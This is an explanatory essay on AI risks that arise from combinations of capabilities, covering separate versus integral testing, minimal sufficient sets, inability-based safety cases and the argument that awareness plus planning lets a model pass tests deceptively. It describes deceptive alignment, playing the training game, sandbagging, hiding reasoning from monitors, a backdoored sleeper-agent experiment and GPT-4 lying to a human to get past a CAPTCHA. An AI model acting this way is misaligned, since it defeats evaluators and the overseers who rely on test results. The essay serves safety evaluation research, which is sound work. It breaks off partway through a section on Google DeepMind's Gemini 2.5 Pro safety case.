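# Dangers that arise only from combinations of AI capabilities

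## How capabilities combine to make a harm possible

A combination hazard is a harm that is possible only when two or more capabilities, tools or permissions are present together. Bleach and ammonia, for example, can sit under the same sink for years, but mixing them produces a toxic gas. AI systems can pose the same kind of hazard. Developers and government institutes test new AI models for dangerous capabilities, but they often test one capability at a time and may miss a harm that requires two.

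According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, would require the system to combine several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and outside the laboratory. The report judged that the models of early 2026 could not do this. That judgement will date quickly, but loss of control would still require the same combination of capabilities in later models.

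Researchers have proposed three ways to deal with such hazards: showing that a system lacks a capability the harm requires, testing the capabilities together, and estimating the combined danger from measurements of the individual capabilities, with a margin for error. Much of the disagreement over these approaches is about which capabilities a harm requires and how they combine.

### From reactor tests to AI tests

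Some AI researchers now ask whether AI behaviour can be divided into separate phenomena, as nuclear engineers have long done with reactor accidents. During an accident, coolant rushes out through a break, steam separates from water and heat moves between surfaces, all at the same time. Engineers study these phenomena one by one in separate-effects tests, and they also run integral experiments, which follow a whole reactor system through an accident. A matrix of separate-effects tests that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency published in 1994 covers 67 phenomena, 187 test facilities and 2,094 tests. The agency keeps another matrix for integral experiments, which engineers use to check how accurately their computer codes predict the course of an accident. By 2007, engineers had been running both kinds of experiment for thirty years, according to Aksan's *Validation Matrices* (2007). Henry, in *The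 Development and Benchmarking of Integral Thermal-hydraulics Codes*, explains that engineers must check both the model of each process and the response of all the models together, because the processes depend on one another.

Analysing the parts of an AI system separately may not reveal the risks of the whole. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a modern neural network can't be divided into such parts. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) raises a related concern about agents, AI systems that act over many steps with tools and memory. Classical software testing assumes that evidence about components, plus a limited set of integration tests, supports claims about the whole system.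 Agents, however, often fail through interactions between the planner, memory, tools and users, a problem the paper calls a "decomposition mismatch". It still treats component tests as necessary. Its survey of 262 papers measures where researchers have concentrated their work, so it doesn't estimate how often agents fail through these interactions.

A single-capability test is meant to measure one capability on its own, while a whole-task test requires several capabilities to work together from start to finish. Isolating one capability is hard because most tasks depend on earlier ones. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, measures success at a task with no help, with correct answers to the prerequisite tasks, and with false answers to them. For example, if a model has to read the labels on a chart and then compare the bars, and it fails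 unaided but succeeds when given the right labels, its weakness was in reading the labels. The method can separate a task only from the prerequisites that the researchers listed.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

A locksmith can open most front doors without a key. This is a capability, something she can do when she tries. She opens doors only for the people who live there, which is a propensity, something she tends to do when she has the choice. Whether she could get into a particular house tonight also depends on her affordances, the tools, permissions and access that her surroundings give her. For example, she needs to have her picks with her and be able to reach the door. Her capability and affordances together make a burglary possible, and her propensity affects whether she commits one.

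A capability need not be one the maker intended. *Capabilities* (2024), a philosophical paper, gives the example of a flathead screwdriver, whose function is to drive screws but which also opens paint cans. The paper defines a capability as a disposition whose exercise matters to some organism or group, so the screwdriver gains this one as soon as people have an interest in opening paint cans with it. AI models also have many unintended capabilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which was discovered only after the system's release. One can read this case as a small combination hazard, because the harm required both knowledge of explosives and the ability to read Morse code. Testing the Morse code ability alone would not have revealed the danger.

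The same document treats capability and propensity as separate things to assess and calls the science of both nascent. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate the difference with a system that could produce the best allocation of staff to tasks but favours one gender instead. In experiments on six families of language models, they pushed the models towards tendencies such as risk aversion or a preference for red over blue. Propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with capabilities improved the predictions. The tendencies were mild and the tests were easy multiple-choice questions, so the result supports the distinction but does not show that anyone can measure a propensity for, say, deception equally well.

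Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* traces an AI system's effects back to its behaviour, then to the affordances available to it, and then to its full range of capabilities and propensities. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* adds that affordances determine which capabilities a system has the opportunity to express. Two copies of the same model can therefore carry different risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) contrasts a copy in an isolated test environment with one that talks to users and operates tools. Many affordances come from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, planning steps or repeated attempts.

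Situational awareness is one of two capabilities that come up often in this debate. It is a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, and its ability to act on that knowledge. A model that recognises a safety test as a safety test has some of it, and could try to look safe during the test. *Testbed evals*, a forum post that proposes modelling AI testing on aerospace test rigs and vacuum chambers, acknowledges that unsafe systems in most other industries are not trying to look safe.

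Long-horizon planning is the ability to choose and order many steps towards a distant result and to revise them as circumstances change. It is a large part of long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over long periods without human help. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that carrying out a plan differs from writing one because it also requires tools and delegated authority, and a system may have permission to keep acting while its errors accumulate. The worry is that a model with both planning ability and autonomy could behave well during testing as part of a plan that unfolds later.

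### Four patterns of combination

Take two capabilities, A and B, and treat each as simply present or absent. For a combination hazard the possibilities look like this:

| | B absent | B present |
|---|---|---|
| A absent | Harm not possible | Harm not possible |
| A present | Harm not possible | Harm possible |

The values in the four cells differ for other harms. The figures below are invented and show how many runs out of 100 end in harm. The last column gives the interaction effect, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. It equals the figure for both, minus the figures for A only and B only, plus the figure for neither.

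| Pattern | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | +40 |
| Either enough | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| Effects add | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Direction reverses | 10 | 30 | 10 | 2 | −28 |

In a combination hazard, the harm requires both capabilities. A thief who can crack a safe but cannot get into the building steals nothing, and neither does one who can get in but cannot crack the safe. In other cases, either capability is enough. A system could leak a secret by sending it over a network or by persuading an employee to pass it on, and once it can do one, the other adds little. When capabilities work independently, their effects add, as when a fraudster who writes letters also learns to telephone and reaches a new set of victims.

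Reversal is the unusual case in which capability B determines whether capability A increases or reduces the harm. In this example, A is skill at planning, B is an understanding of side effects, and the harm is accidental damage. Wisakanto and colleagues describe systems that reason and plan well but understand the wider consequences of their actions badly, and so carry out unsafe plans competently. In such a system, better planning raises the damage from 10 runs to 30 in the table. If the system also understands side effects, the same planning skill lowers the damage from 10 runs to 2, because the system plans around the accidents.

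Whether two capabilities interact depends on the scale used to measure the harm. Suppose the four figures were 1 with neither capability, 2 with A, 3 with B and 6 with both. Counted in runs, A and B together add 5, which is 2 more than the sum of what each adds alone. Measured as ratios, there is no interaction, because A doubles the harm, B triples it, and together they multiply it by six. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly warn that in an S-shaped risk score, a positive interaction term in the formula does not guarantee a positive interaction in the score itself.

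Some combinations also change the kind of harm that occurs, which cannot be detected by counting harmful runs. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to check whether each pair of system features opens a route to harm that neither opens alone, makes an existing risk larger, or turns a risk into a different one. The first case corresponds to "both needed".

Treating capabilities as present or absent is a simplification, because they come in degrees. Sienicki and Sienicki note that several moderate capabilities may support effective action within a suitable workflow. A capability therefore counts as present only if it is strong enough for the harm in question, and the strength needed may depend on everything else the system can do. Wisakanto and colleagues look for these levels by raising one feature to the highest level plausible for the system, holding all others fixed, and asking which new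 harms become possible.

### Minimal sufficient sets

With more than two capabilities, a table becomes clumsy, so it is easier to list the groups of capabilities that are enough to make the harm possible. Such a group is a minimal sufficient set if removing any one capability means the rest are no longer enough. Engineers call this a minimal cut set in fault-tree analysis, which traces a failure back to the events that could produce it. A capability is necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, which means the harm cannot occur without it.

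Suppose the harm is an AI system stealing a company's confidential files. Capability A is breaking into the server that holds them, B is writing a program that slips data past the company's network controls, and C is persuading an employee to carry the data out. The theft needs A together with either B or C. Of the eight possible combinations, including the one with no capabilities, three make the theft possible: A with B, A with C, and all three together. The set of all three is sufficient but not minimal, because the theft is still possible without B or without C. The two minimal sufficient sets are therefore {A, B} and {A, C}. A is the only capability in both, so it is the only necessary one.

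A test that finds no B therefore does little to rule out the harm, since the system may use C to go through the employee instead. Solid evidence that A is missing rules out both routes, which is why some safety arguments try to bound a single capability. These arguments hold only if the list of minimal sufficient sets is complete. If an employee with access to the server could be talked into copying the files herself, C would be sufficient alone and A would no longer be necessary. A substitute route is a minimal sufficient set that leaves out the capability thought to be necessary. Some harms have no necessary capability. For example, if the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C, D}, no capability belongs to both.

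Sienicki and Sienicki object that scoring each capability from 0 to 1 and multiplying the scores makes every capability necessary, because a single zero makes the product zero. They want a justification for that in each case. They observe that one brief action can have lasting effects without long operation, and that a system without tools can still act through people who follow its advice. In the file example, A × B × C is zero whenever B is absent, even though A and C together are enough for the harm. With 1 for present and 0 for absent, A × (1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)) fits the example, because the second factor is zero only when B and C are both missing.

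Minimal sufficient sets can have more than two members. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a set of three: advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity, and privileged access to a system. They say the three together could enable sophisticated attack planning that no smaller selection from them would allow. They offer this as an illustration and report no experiment on it, but it shows how a search through pairs could miss a dangerous combination. Searching larger groups takes more work, since twenty features make 190 pairs but 1,140 triples. For larger groups, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend working from catalogues of known and imagined threats instead of checking every combination.

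### When more capability never makes a harm less possible

A harm is monotone if any set of capabilities and affordances that makes it possible still makes it possible after more are added.

Two inferences depend on monotonicity, the assumption that adding a capability never removes a system's ability to do a harm. First, if capabilities A and B are together sufficient for a harm, any system with both can do it, whatever else the system can do. Second, if a model with every available tool cannot do the harm, the same model with fewer tools cannot do it either, so testing the version with every tool covers the others. Without monotonicity, both inferences fail, and a tester would have to examine each version separately.

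When a system is trying to cause harm, it is reasonable to assume that an extra skill won't make it less likely to succeed, since it can leave the skill unused. The standard statistical model of test performance also has this property. In the form that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use, the chance of success at a task is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where θ is the system's capability, b the difficulty of the task and a the steepness of the curve. The chance is one half when capability equals difficulty and rises as capability grows, so if the task is harmful, more capability makes harm more likely. Real AI models may not follow this pattern, for instance if having many extra tools makes a model less likely to use the one it needs.

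Unlike capabilities, propensities are modeled by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues with a hill-shaped curve, because too much or too little of a tendency can spoil a task. They imagine a system that likes red and has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to make the system choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200, the preference has to be much stronger to cause the same mistake.

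Accidents are also an exception to the pattern. In the reversal example, a better grasp of side effects reduced the number of runs with damage from 30 to 2, so a more capable system did less harm, though it could presumably still cause the damage on purpose. Sienicki and Sienicki do not assume that more of any one factor always means more danger, and note that the same added capability might help to catch errors in one deployment and assist a harmful user in another. Anyone who claims that a harm is monotone therefore has to specify whether they mean what a system could do on purpose or how often things go wrong.

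## The case that separate tests miss the danger

Situational awareness and long-horizon planning are an unusual combination hazard because together they can affect test results as well as contribute to harm. A restaurant owner who usually keeps a filthy kitchen will fail a health inspection if they can only recognise the inspector or only organise a clean-up. An owner who can do both may clean up for every inspection and leave the kitchen filthy for the rest of the year.

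In its strongest form, the argument about AI models has five premises:

1. A model with situational awareness can often tell that it is in a test, and it knows that its developers will retrain it or hold it back if it misbehaves.
2. A model with this awareness but no long-horizon planning does nothing with the fact. If it has a harmful goal, it pursues that goal at the first chance, in front of the testers.
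3. A model that plans over long periods but lacks awareness makes plans that ignore its overseers. If it has a harmful goal, the testers see that too.
4. A model with both capabilities can work out that good behaviour now leads to release, and that release brings better opportunities. If it has a harmful goal that reaches beyond the test, it has a reason to behave well until then.
5. Testers therefore get the same clean result from this model as from a harmless one.

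If the premises hold, clean results from a model with only awareness and from a model with only planning do not show that a model with both is safe. A clean result from the model with both is also weak evidence of safety, because the model may have deliberately behaved well during the test.

### How a model could pass by waiting

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, compare two versions of a situationally aware model whose goal differs from the one its trainers reward. The first version looks only one step ahead, so it acts on its own goal during training, and training changes it until it does what the trainers want. The second plans far ahead. It does what the trainers want from the start, which protects its goal from change, and acts on that goal once training is over. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment, which means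 behaving in ways that earn high reward mainly because doing so serves some other goal.

Both versions have awareness, so the comparison covers only half of the argument. The following example, with invented figures, adds a planner without awareness. Suppose training lasts 10 rounds and use after release lasts 1,000. In each round, the model either acts on its own goal and scores one point toward it, or does what the trainers want and scores none. If the model acts on its goal during training, the trainers correct it and it scores no more points toward that goal. The table gives the points each kind of model expects.

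| Capabilities | Act on the goal now | Wait until release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | Act now |
| Awareness only | 1 | 0 | Act now |
| Planning only | 1,010 | 1,000 | Act now |
| Both | 1 | 1,000 | Wait |

The planner without awareness predicts a point in all 1,010 rounds because it doesn't account for the trainers stepping in. It acts at once and the trainers catch it, and only the model with both capabilities waits.

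Neither capability has to be very strong for this to happen. An aware model starts to wait when it can look 12 rounds ahead, because it then expects two points after release instead of one now. It doesn't have to be sure that it is in training either. If it can look ahead all 1,010 rounds, a 1% chance of correction is enough to make waiting the better choice. But these results depend on waiting carrying little risk. The model would gain less by waiting if training might change its goal anyway, or if the developers might replace it before release.

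The second premise is too strong, because a model can use awareness without a long plan. Ngo and colleagues describe models that exploit mistakes in how people score them, for example by telling only the lies that the available checks can't catch. A model could do this to get a better score on a single answer, so awareness alone can spoil some tests. The premise does hold for good behaviour that puts the model at a disadvantage now and benefits it only after the test.

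### The harmful goal is a further condition

The two capabilities make deception possible, but a model without a harmful goal has nothing to hide, so the danger also requires a propensity to pursue something its developers would reject. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats this as a separate step and describes a faulty goal that still falls short of the danger. In his example, an AI system runs an electrical grid and, because of a problem with its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system isn't trying to gain control of anything or to stop anyone from repairing it.

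Carlsmith argues that many faulty goals would lead a capable planner to seek power, because money, computing resources and continued operation help with almost any objective. He presents this as an empirical claim that could be false, since training might produce systems that plan well but never consider seizing power. He also notes that power-seeking depends on circumstances as well as goals. For example, few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

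The goal can come from a person instead of the model. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy. The model then has no reason to deceive its testers, and the argument about awareness and planning does not apply.

The chance that a model has a harmful goal may rise as it becomes more capable, in which case the two can't be studied separately. In *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, Redwood Research expects models with more powerful opaque reasoning (reasoning that people can't read) to be more likely to develop goals that lead them to deceive their developers. It also expects developers to give more capable models wider access and less supervision, and these models to be better at gaining power if they try. Because these changes reinforce one another, it expects the risk to rise rapidly. Its rough guess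 is that AI systems able to triple the pace of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover, if their developer made no special effort to prevent it. The figure rises to about 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for full automation. Redwood Research calls these numbers, which come from judgement, not experiment, very uncertain.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model may be hiding a harmful goal. Suppose that 100 models out of 1,000 have a harmful goal, that harmless models always pass, and that the test catches 90% of the harmful ones. Then 900 harmless models and 10 harmful ones pass, so about 1.1% of the models that pass are harmful. Now suppose that the harmful models can recognise the test and behave well until it ends, so that it catches only 10% of them. Then 90 harmful models pass, and about 9.1% of the models that pass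 are harmful. That is close to the 10% before the test, so the testers have learned very little.

A model that recognises a test can behave well whether the test requires one capability or five. A whole-task test therefore does not remove this problem unless the testers can also keep the model from recognising the test or from hiding its goal.

### Why the capabilities might arrive together

The argument would matter less if awareness and planning rarely occurred in the same system. Carlsmith, whose report is one of the fullest statements of the worry, considers systems with three properties:

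- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** the system makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model of the world is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. The system could work out what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off, about as well as a human could, and would use the answer in its plans.

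Some systems have one of these properties without the others. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes a good business plan on request doesn't count as a planner in Carlsmith's sense, because it isn't using the plan to pursue an objective of its own. Advanced capability matters because, without it, a system with the other two properties could hide a harmful goal but be too weak to do much harm after release.

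Carlsmith expects developers to have strong incentives to build systems with all three, though he does not claim that the three must come together. His main reason is that planning and an understanding of the wider situation are useful for running companies, designing experiments and many other jobs. Current methods may also make awareness hard to avoid, since a model trained on huge amounts of internet text will learn a good deal about its own position. He put the chance that such systems would be possible and affordable before 2070 at about 65%. But he notes that people have often predicted that an AI system would need some human ability to do a task, and these predictions have a poor record. He would find it a substantial comfort if systems without planning and strategic awareness turned out to be just as useful.

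His report also describes how the combination could arise across several systems. A company might automate its chief executive's planning with one system that proposes plans, another that predicts their effect on earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides the plans into tasks. Together the systems would have both planning and strategic awareness, though no single one would. Someone who tested the four separately could conclude that the company had no strategic planner.

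In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra makes a stronger claim about co-occurrence, but only for one way of building AI. She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on a wide range of difficult tasks, with people judging much of its work. She assumes that Magma tries to build the most powerful model it can, that the training method keeps working at that level, and that Magma takes only basic safety measures. In this scenario, the same training teaches Alex both to plan and to understand its own situation, especially the people who judge it. Alex learns to plan because Magma chooses tasks that reward long-range planning. Cotra compares Alex's knowledge of its judges to that of an English student who knows how the professor's politics affect the marks.

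In Cotra's scenario, Magma's researchers train Alex against any bad behaviour they find and check the result on fresh examples. Eventually no test they can devise shows Alex behaving deceitfully or illegally. Cotra argues that Alex could reach this point by learning to look safe, which she calls playing the training game. Punishing a failed attempt to seize control might make matters worse by teaching Alex to be more patient. She considers the exact story very unlikely and mainly expects slower progress, with more division of labour between models, but she thinks most of the argument would still apply. The claim that one model will have both capabilities depends more on her assumptions, since developers might instead use many specialised models that plan well only in narrow areas.

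Ngo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering what training rewards. A model that understands its own abilities can choose better between courses of action, and one that understands what people want from AI systems can follow requests better. Planning helps with tasks in which early steps affect much later ones. Training can therefore improve both this understanding and planning, even if no developer sets out to combine them. This is a reason to expect both in highly capable models, but it doesn't show how strong either has to be before a model would use them together.

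These accounts also differ over what awareness includes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) presents Carlsmith's properties alongside a narrower precondition, that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Strategic awareness does not guarantee this knowledge. A system might understand very well what it could do with more computing power and still be unable to tell a test from real work. The argument about tests requires that a system can tell the two apart to some extent, or at least that it suspects a test strongly enough to affect its plans.

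### Evidence that models have both

Most of the early evidence is about awareness. Ngo and colleagues asked a March 2023 version of GPT-4 difficult questions about things like its architecture and training, and it answered 85% correctly without being shown examples. It also correctly classified every news article it was given by whether the article could have been part of the text it first learned from. When they removed explicit dates, it used other clues, such as a person having a different job from the one they held when the model was trained. This shows that the model could tell newer text from older text, which is easier than telling a safety test from ordinary use.

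In a separate incident that OpenAI reported in 2023, an early version of GPT-4 combined the two capabilities on a very small scale. It needed a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot, and told the person that it had a visual impairment. The model used a fact about itself to complete a step in a task. But the plan was short, and one incident can't show how often a model would do this.

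Ngo and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and others that bears on whether developers could remove such behaviour. The researchers trained language models to behave well when the date indicated training and badly when it indicated use. Ordinary safety training often failed to remove this difference in the largest models. The experiment doesn't show that a model would develop a plan of this kind unprompted, because the researchers trained in both the bad behaviour and its trigger.

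Carlsmith recounts an older case in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms could reproduce. His program moved each mutant to an isolated test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing in the test environment and resume outside it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to speed up their reproduction only some of the time, so some slipped through. Selection favoured whatever passed the test, so the organisms needed no long-range plan to defeat it. Some critics accordingly argue that fewer capabilities are enough for the danger.

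GPT-4's scores are a sign that awareness appeared early, but they are a poor guide to current models because GPT-4 is several generations old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the combination of capabilities that loss of control would require. Behaving well in a test and differently afterwards requires much less, so a model could be able to fool a test without being able to escape human control. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that evidence for one step on the way to a catastrophe does not automatically support the whole route. Here the steps include recognising a test, having a goal that conflicts with the developers' wishes, forming a plan that extends past the test, and being able to carry it out.

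### Combinations that nobody thinks to test

Separate tests can also miss a danger when no model is hiding anything. Wisakanto and colleagues criticise AI developers' safety frameworks for concentrating on specific capabilities, such as deception and situational awareness, while overlooking how capabilities interact. They propose instead aspect interaction analysis, the search described earlier for pairs of features that open, enlarge or change a route to harm.

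Wisakanto and colleagues draw the features from three parts of their classification: capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances. Their combination of reasoning, cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access includes one feature from each part, which makes it easy to miss. One team might test the model's reasoning and another its knowledge of security, but the model might get access only months later, when a customer connects it to a network. They suggest varying the features in such a set to see which combinations raise the risk most, so that testers know where to focus.

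This trio poses a simpler problem than awareness and planning. Testers could give a model the knowledge and the access in an isolated copy of a network and see whether it plans an attack. If the model isn't hiding its behaviour, the main difficulties are thinking of the combination and paying for the test. With awareness and planning, testers may run the right test on the right combination and still get a misleading result.

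### Testing for harm and measuring a capability

Single-capability tests can be informative about combination hazards if they measure how strong the capability is, but not if they only look for the harm itself. People sometimes conclude that neither kind is informative. A bowl of ammonia on its own never produces the gas that it would produce with bleach, whether it holds a spoonful or a litre. Weighing the bowl shows how much ammonia there is, which watching for the gas cannot do.

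If a harm requires both awareness and planning, a model with awareness alone will not cause it. A test for that harm will therefore find nothing, whether the model's awareness is slight or excellent, whereas a test of awareness can measure the difference. GPT-4 did nothing harmful when it answered questions about its own training, but its 85% score was a measure of its awareness.

A test that looks for harm from one capability cannot rule out a harm that needs two. If the two are awareness and planning, a clean result may mean little even when the model has both. Separate tests are still useful, because measuring each capability can show whether a model is close to having the combination.

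Results from separate tests can put limits on how often two capabilities occur together. Suppose that a model recognises tests in 60% of episodes and plans far enough ahead in 70% of the same episodes. It must then do both in at least 30% of episodes and at most 60%. If the model recognised tests in only 2% of episodes, the overlap could not exceed 2%, however well it planned. Inability arguments, which are meant to show that a system lacks something the harm requires, use this kind of reasoning.

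Redwood Research describes using such measurements in "trustedness evaluations", which measure capabilities such as opaque reasoning to judge whether a model could plausibly be deceiving its developers. Developers don't have to catch the model doing anything wrong to make this judgment. If a weaker model lacks the capabilities it would need to deceive them, they can treat it as trustworthy when they design safeguards against stronger models.

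High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. A model that solves a problem fairly has the ability to solve it, but a model that fails may only have needed a better prompt or more attempts. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that capability tests set a lower bound on what a model can do, and they expect testers to fall short of its full ability in most cases. A model with both awareness and planning might also fail on purpose. A low score is therefore most convincing when testers have tried hard to raise it and have separate evidence that the model did not fail on purpose.

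## The case for bounding one necessary capability

If a harm requires capabilities A and B together, an inability argument needs to show only that the AI system lacks one of them. Solid evidence that the system lacks B rules out the harm, however strong the system is at A. A safe-deposit box that needs both the bank's key and the customer's works the same way. A thief who can't get the customer's key can't open it, however easily he could steal the bank's.

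Bounding one necessary capability saves testers a good deal of work. They don't have to build the dangerous combination or find out what goals the model has, and they can choose whichever capability is easier to measure. But the argument then depends entirely on whether the harm really requires that capability and whether the system really lacks it. The argument fails if the system can cause the same harm another way.

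### The probability bound

Testers can rarely be certain that a capability is missing. At best, they can estimate the probability that the model has it at a harmful level. As with the overlap between recognising tests and planning ahead, the probability that the model has both capabilities is at most the smaller of the two separate probabilities:

P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

Any model with both capabilities A and B has B, so the probability of having both can't be higher than the probability of having B. If the probability is 0.9 for A and 0.05 for B, the probability of both is at most 0.05. Testers don't need to know whether the two capabilities tend to appear together, because the limit holds either way.

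Now suppose that the model has A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.6. The probability that it has both is at most 0.6. It lacks A with probability 0.1 and lacks B with probability 0.4, so it lacks at least one of them with probability at most 0.5. The probability that it has both is therefore between 0.5 and 0.6.

| P(A) | P(B) | Lowest possible P(A and B) | If A and B are independent | Highest possible P(A and B) |
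|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.6 |

The bound is reassuring only if one of the probabilities is small. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the capabilities are independent, in which case two probabilities of 0.3 give a 0.09 probability of having both. If the same training tends to produce both capabilities, as both Cotra and Ngo et al. expect for awareness and planning, that probability could be as high as 0.3.

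Any doubt about whether the harm requires B adds to the bound. Suppose the probability that the model has B is 0.05, and the probability that it could cause the harm by a route that doesn't use B is 0.10. The probability that the harm is possible could then be as high as 0.15. Better tests of B might reduce the 0.05 to zero, but the bound would still be 0.10.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

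A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how a developer might write one about scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

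P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(the system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(an unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

The second and third factors are conditional on what comes before them, so the formula doesn't require independence. No factor can exceed 1, so the product can't exceed the smallest factor. If the probability that the system can scheme is 0.05, the total risk is at most 0.05, even if every system that can scheme does so and succeeds. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the reasoning and warn that actual numbers would very likely be miscalibrated.

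Balesni and colleagues describe two kinds of inability argument. A developer can argue that the system is unable to scheme, which makes the first factor small, or that a scheming system would be too weak to cause an unacceptable outcome even if nobody tried to stop it, which makes the third factor small. A control argument also concerns the third factor, but it relies on safeguards that would stop a system that was trying to cause harm. Balesni and colleagues thought the science of alignment was too immature to base the main argument on the middle factor. They reported that developers in 2024 were relying mainly on inability arguments.

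Pretending to cooperate until release is only one form of scheming in their analysis. A system could also escape oversight, disable it, or change what its overseers want. A system is fairly easy to monitor if it can only reason about such plans openly in its written output. Monitoring is harder if the system can disguise that reasoning, and harder still if it can reason without writing anything down.

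### What the argument requires

An inability argument requires four things:

1. **Necessity:** the harm can't occur without the capability.
2. **A known harmful level:** the testers know how strong the capability has to be before the harm becomes possible.
3. **A revealing test:** the test would show the capability if the model had it.
4. **A margin:** the model falls far enough below the harmful level to allow for measurement errors and for improvements before the next test.

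As in the stolen-files example, showing that a capability is necessary requires a complete list of routes to the harm. Balesni and colleagues suggest graphing the relevant capabilities and their dependencies, then choosing tasks to measure them, running those tasks and combining the results. They note that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that such an analysis is complete. Even the claim that harm from scheming requires the ability to scheme has an exception, because a malicious person might train a model to carry out a plan that the model could not have devised.

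It matters how much of a capability the harm requires, because capabilities come in degrees. A school might reasonably say that a pupil who knows forty words of French can't speak it, but forty words could be enough to order lunch. If nobody has worked out the level the harm requires, a low score doesn't show that the model is safe.

A test reveals what a model can do only if its tasks cover the capability and resemble real use closely enough, and the testers get the model to perform near its best. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which covers the tests and safeguards for one of its coding models, reports that OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it uses biology tests to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Otherwise, a model that declined to answer could appear not to know the answer.

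Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, is much harder to deal with. Developers could watch a model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging, try to prevent it, or argue that the model is incapable of it. Balesni and colleagues point out that this last argument becomes circular when the test measures the very capabilities that sandbagging would require. They also discuss preventing sandbagging by training the model on good answers to questions like those in the test. A model trained this way should have difficulty deliberately failing new questions of the same kind. This works less reliably for long tasks, because the model's own actions can lead it into situations unlike the training examples.

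For the margin, Balesni and colleagues recommend testing at regular steps in general capability, so that a sudden jump or an odd drop in performance stands out. The margin also has to allow for tools and access. They warn that as systems become more autonomous, it becomes harder to argue that a system is safe because it lacks certain tools or access, since a highly autonomous system might obtain them itself.

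### What repeated failure shows

A model that fails every attempt at a dangerous task could still have some chance of success, but the number of attempts limits how large that chance could plausibly be. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this result the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the success rate after n independent failures. If the true rate were higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

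The limit is therefore about 3% after 100 failures and 1% after 300. In OpenAI's exercises on simulated computer networks, a model fails a scenario only if none of its 16 attempts succeeds. For such a scenario, the rule gives an upper limit of about 19%, and the exact calculation gives 17%. If the success rate were 17% per attempt, someone who tried five times would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that fails a scenario could therefore still be quite useful to an attacker willing to try several times.

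The limit applies only to tasks like those in the test, because the calculation treats each trial as a fresh sample from the situations that matter. Sixteen attempts at one puzzle put a limit on the success rate for that puzzle, but the limit may not hold for a different puzzle, or for the same puzzle with better tools. The rule also assumes that the model is trying, since a model that is sandbagging could fail any number of times at tasks it can do.

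### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument had two parts:

- **The harm requires both capabilities.** To cause severe harm, a model with such goals would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth here means the ability to act without overseers noticing.
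- **The model lacks at least one of them.** Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both, judging by its performance on tasks that stood in for the real situations.

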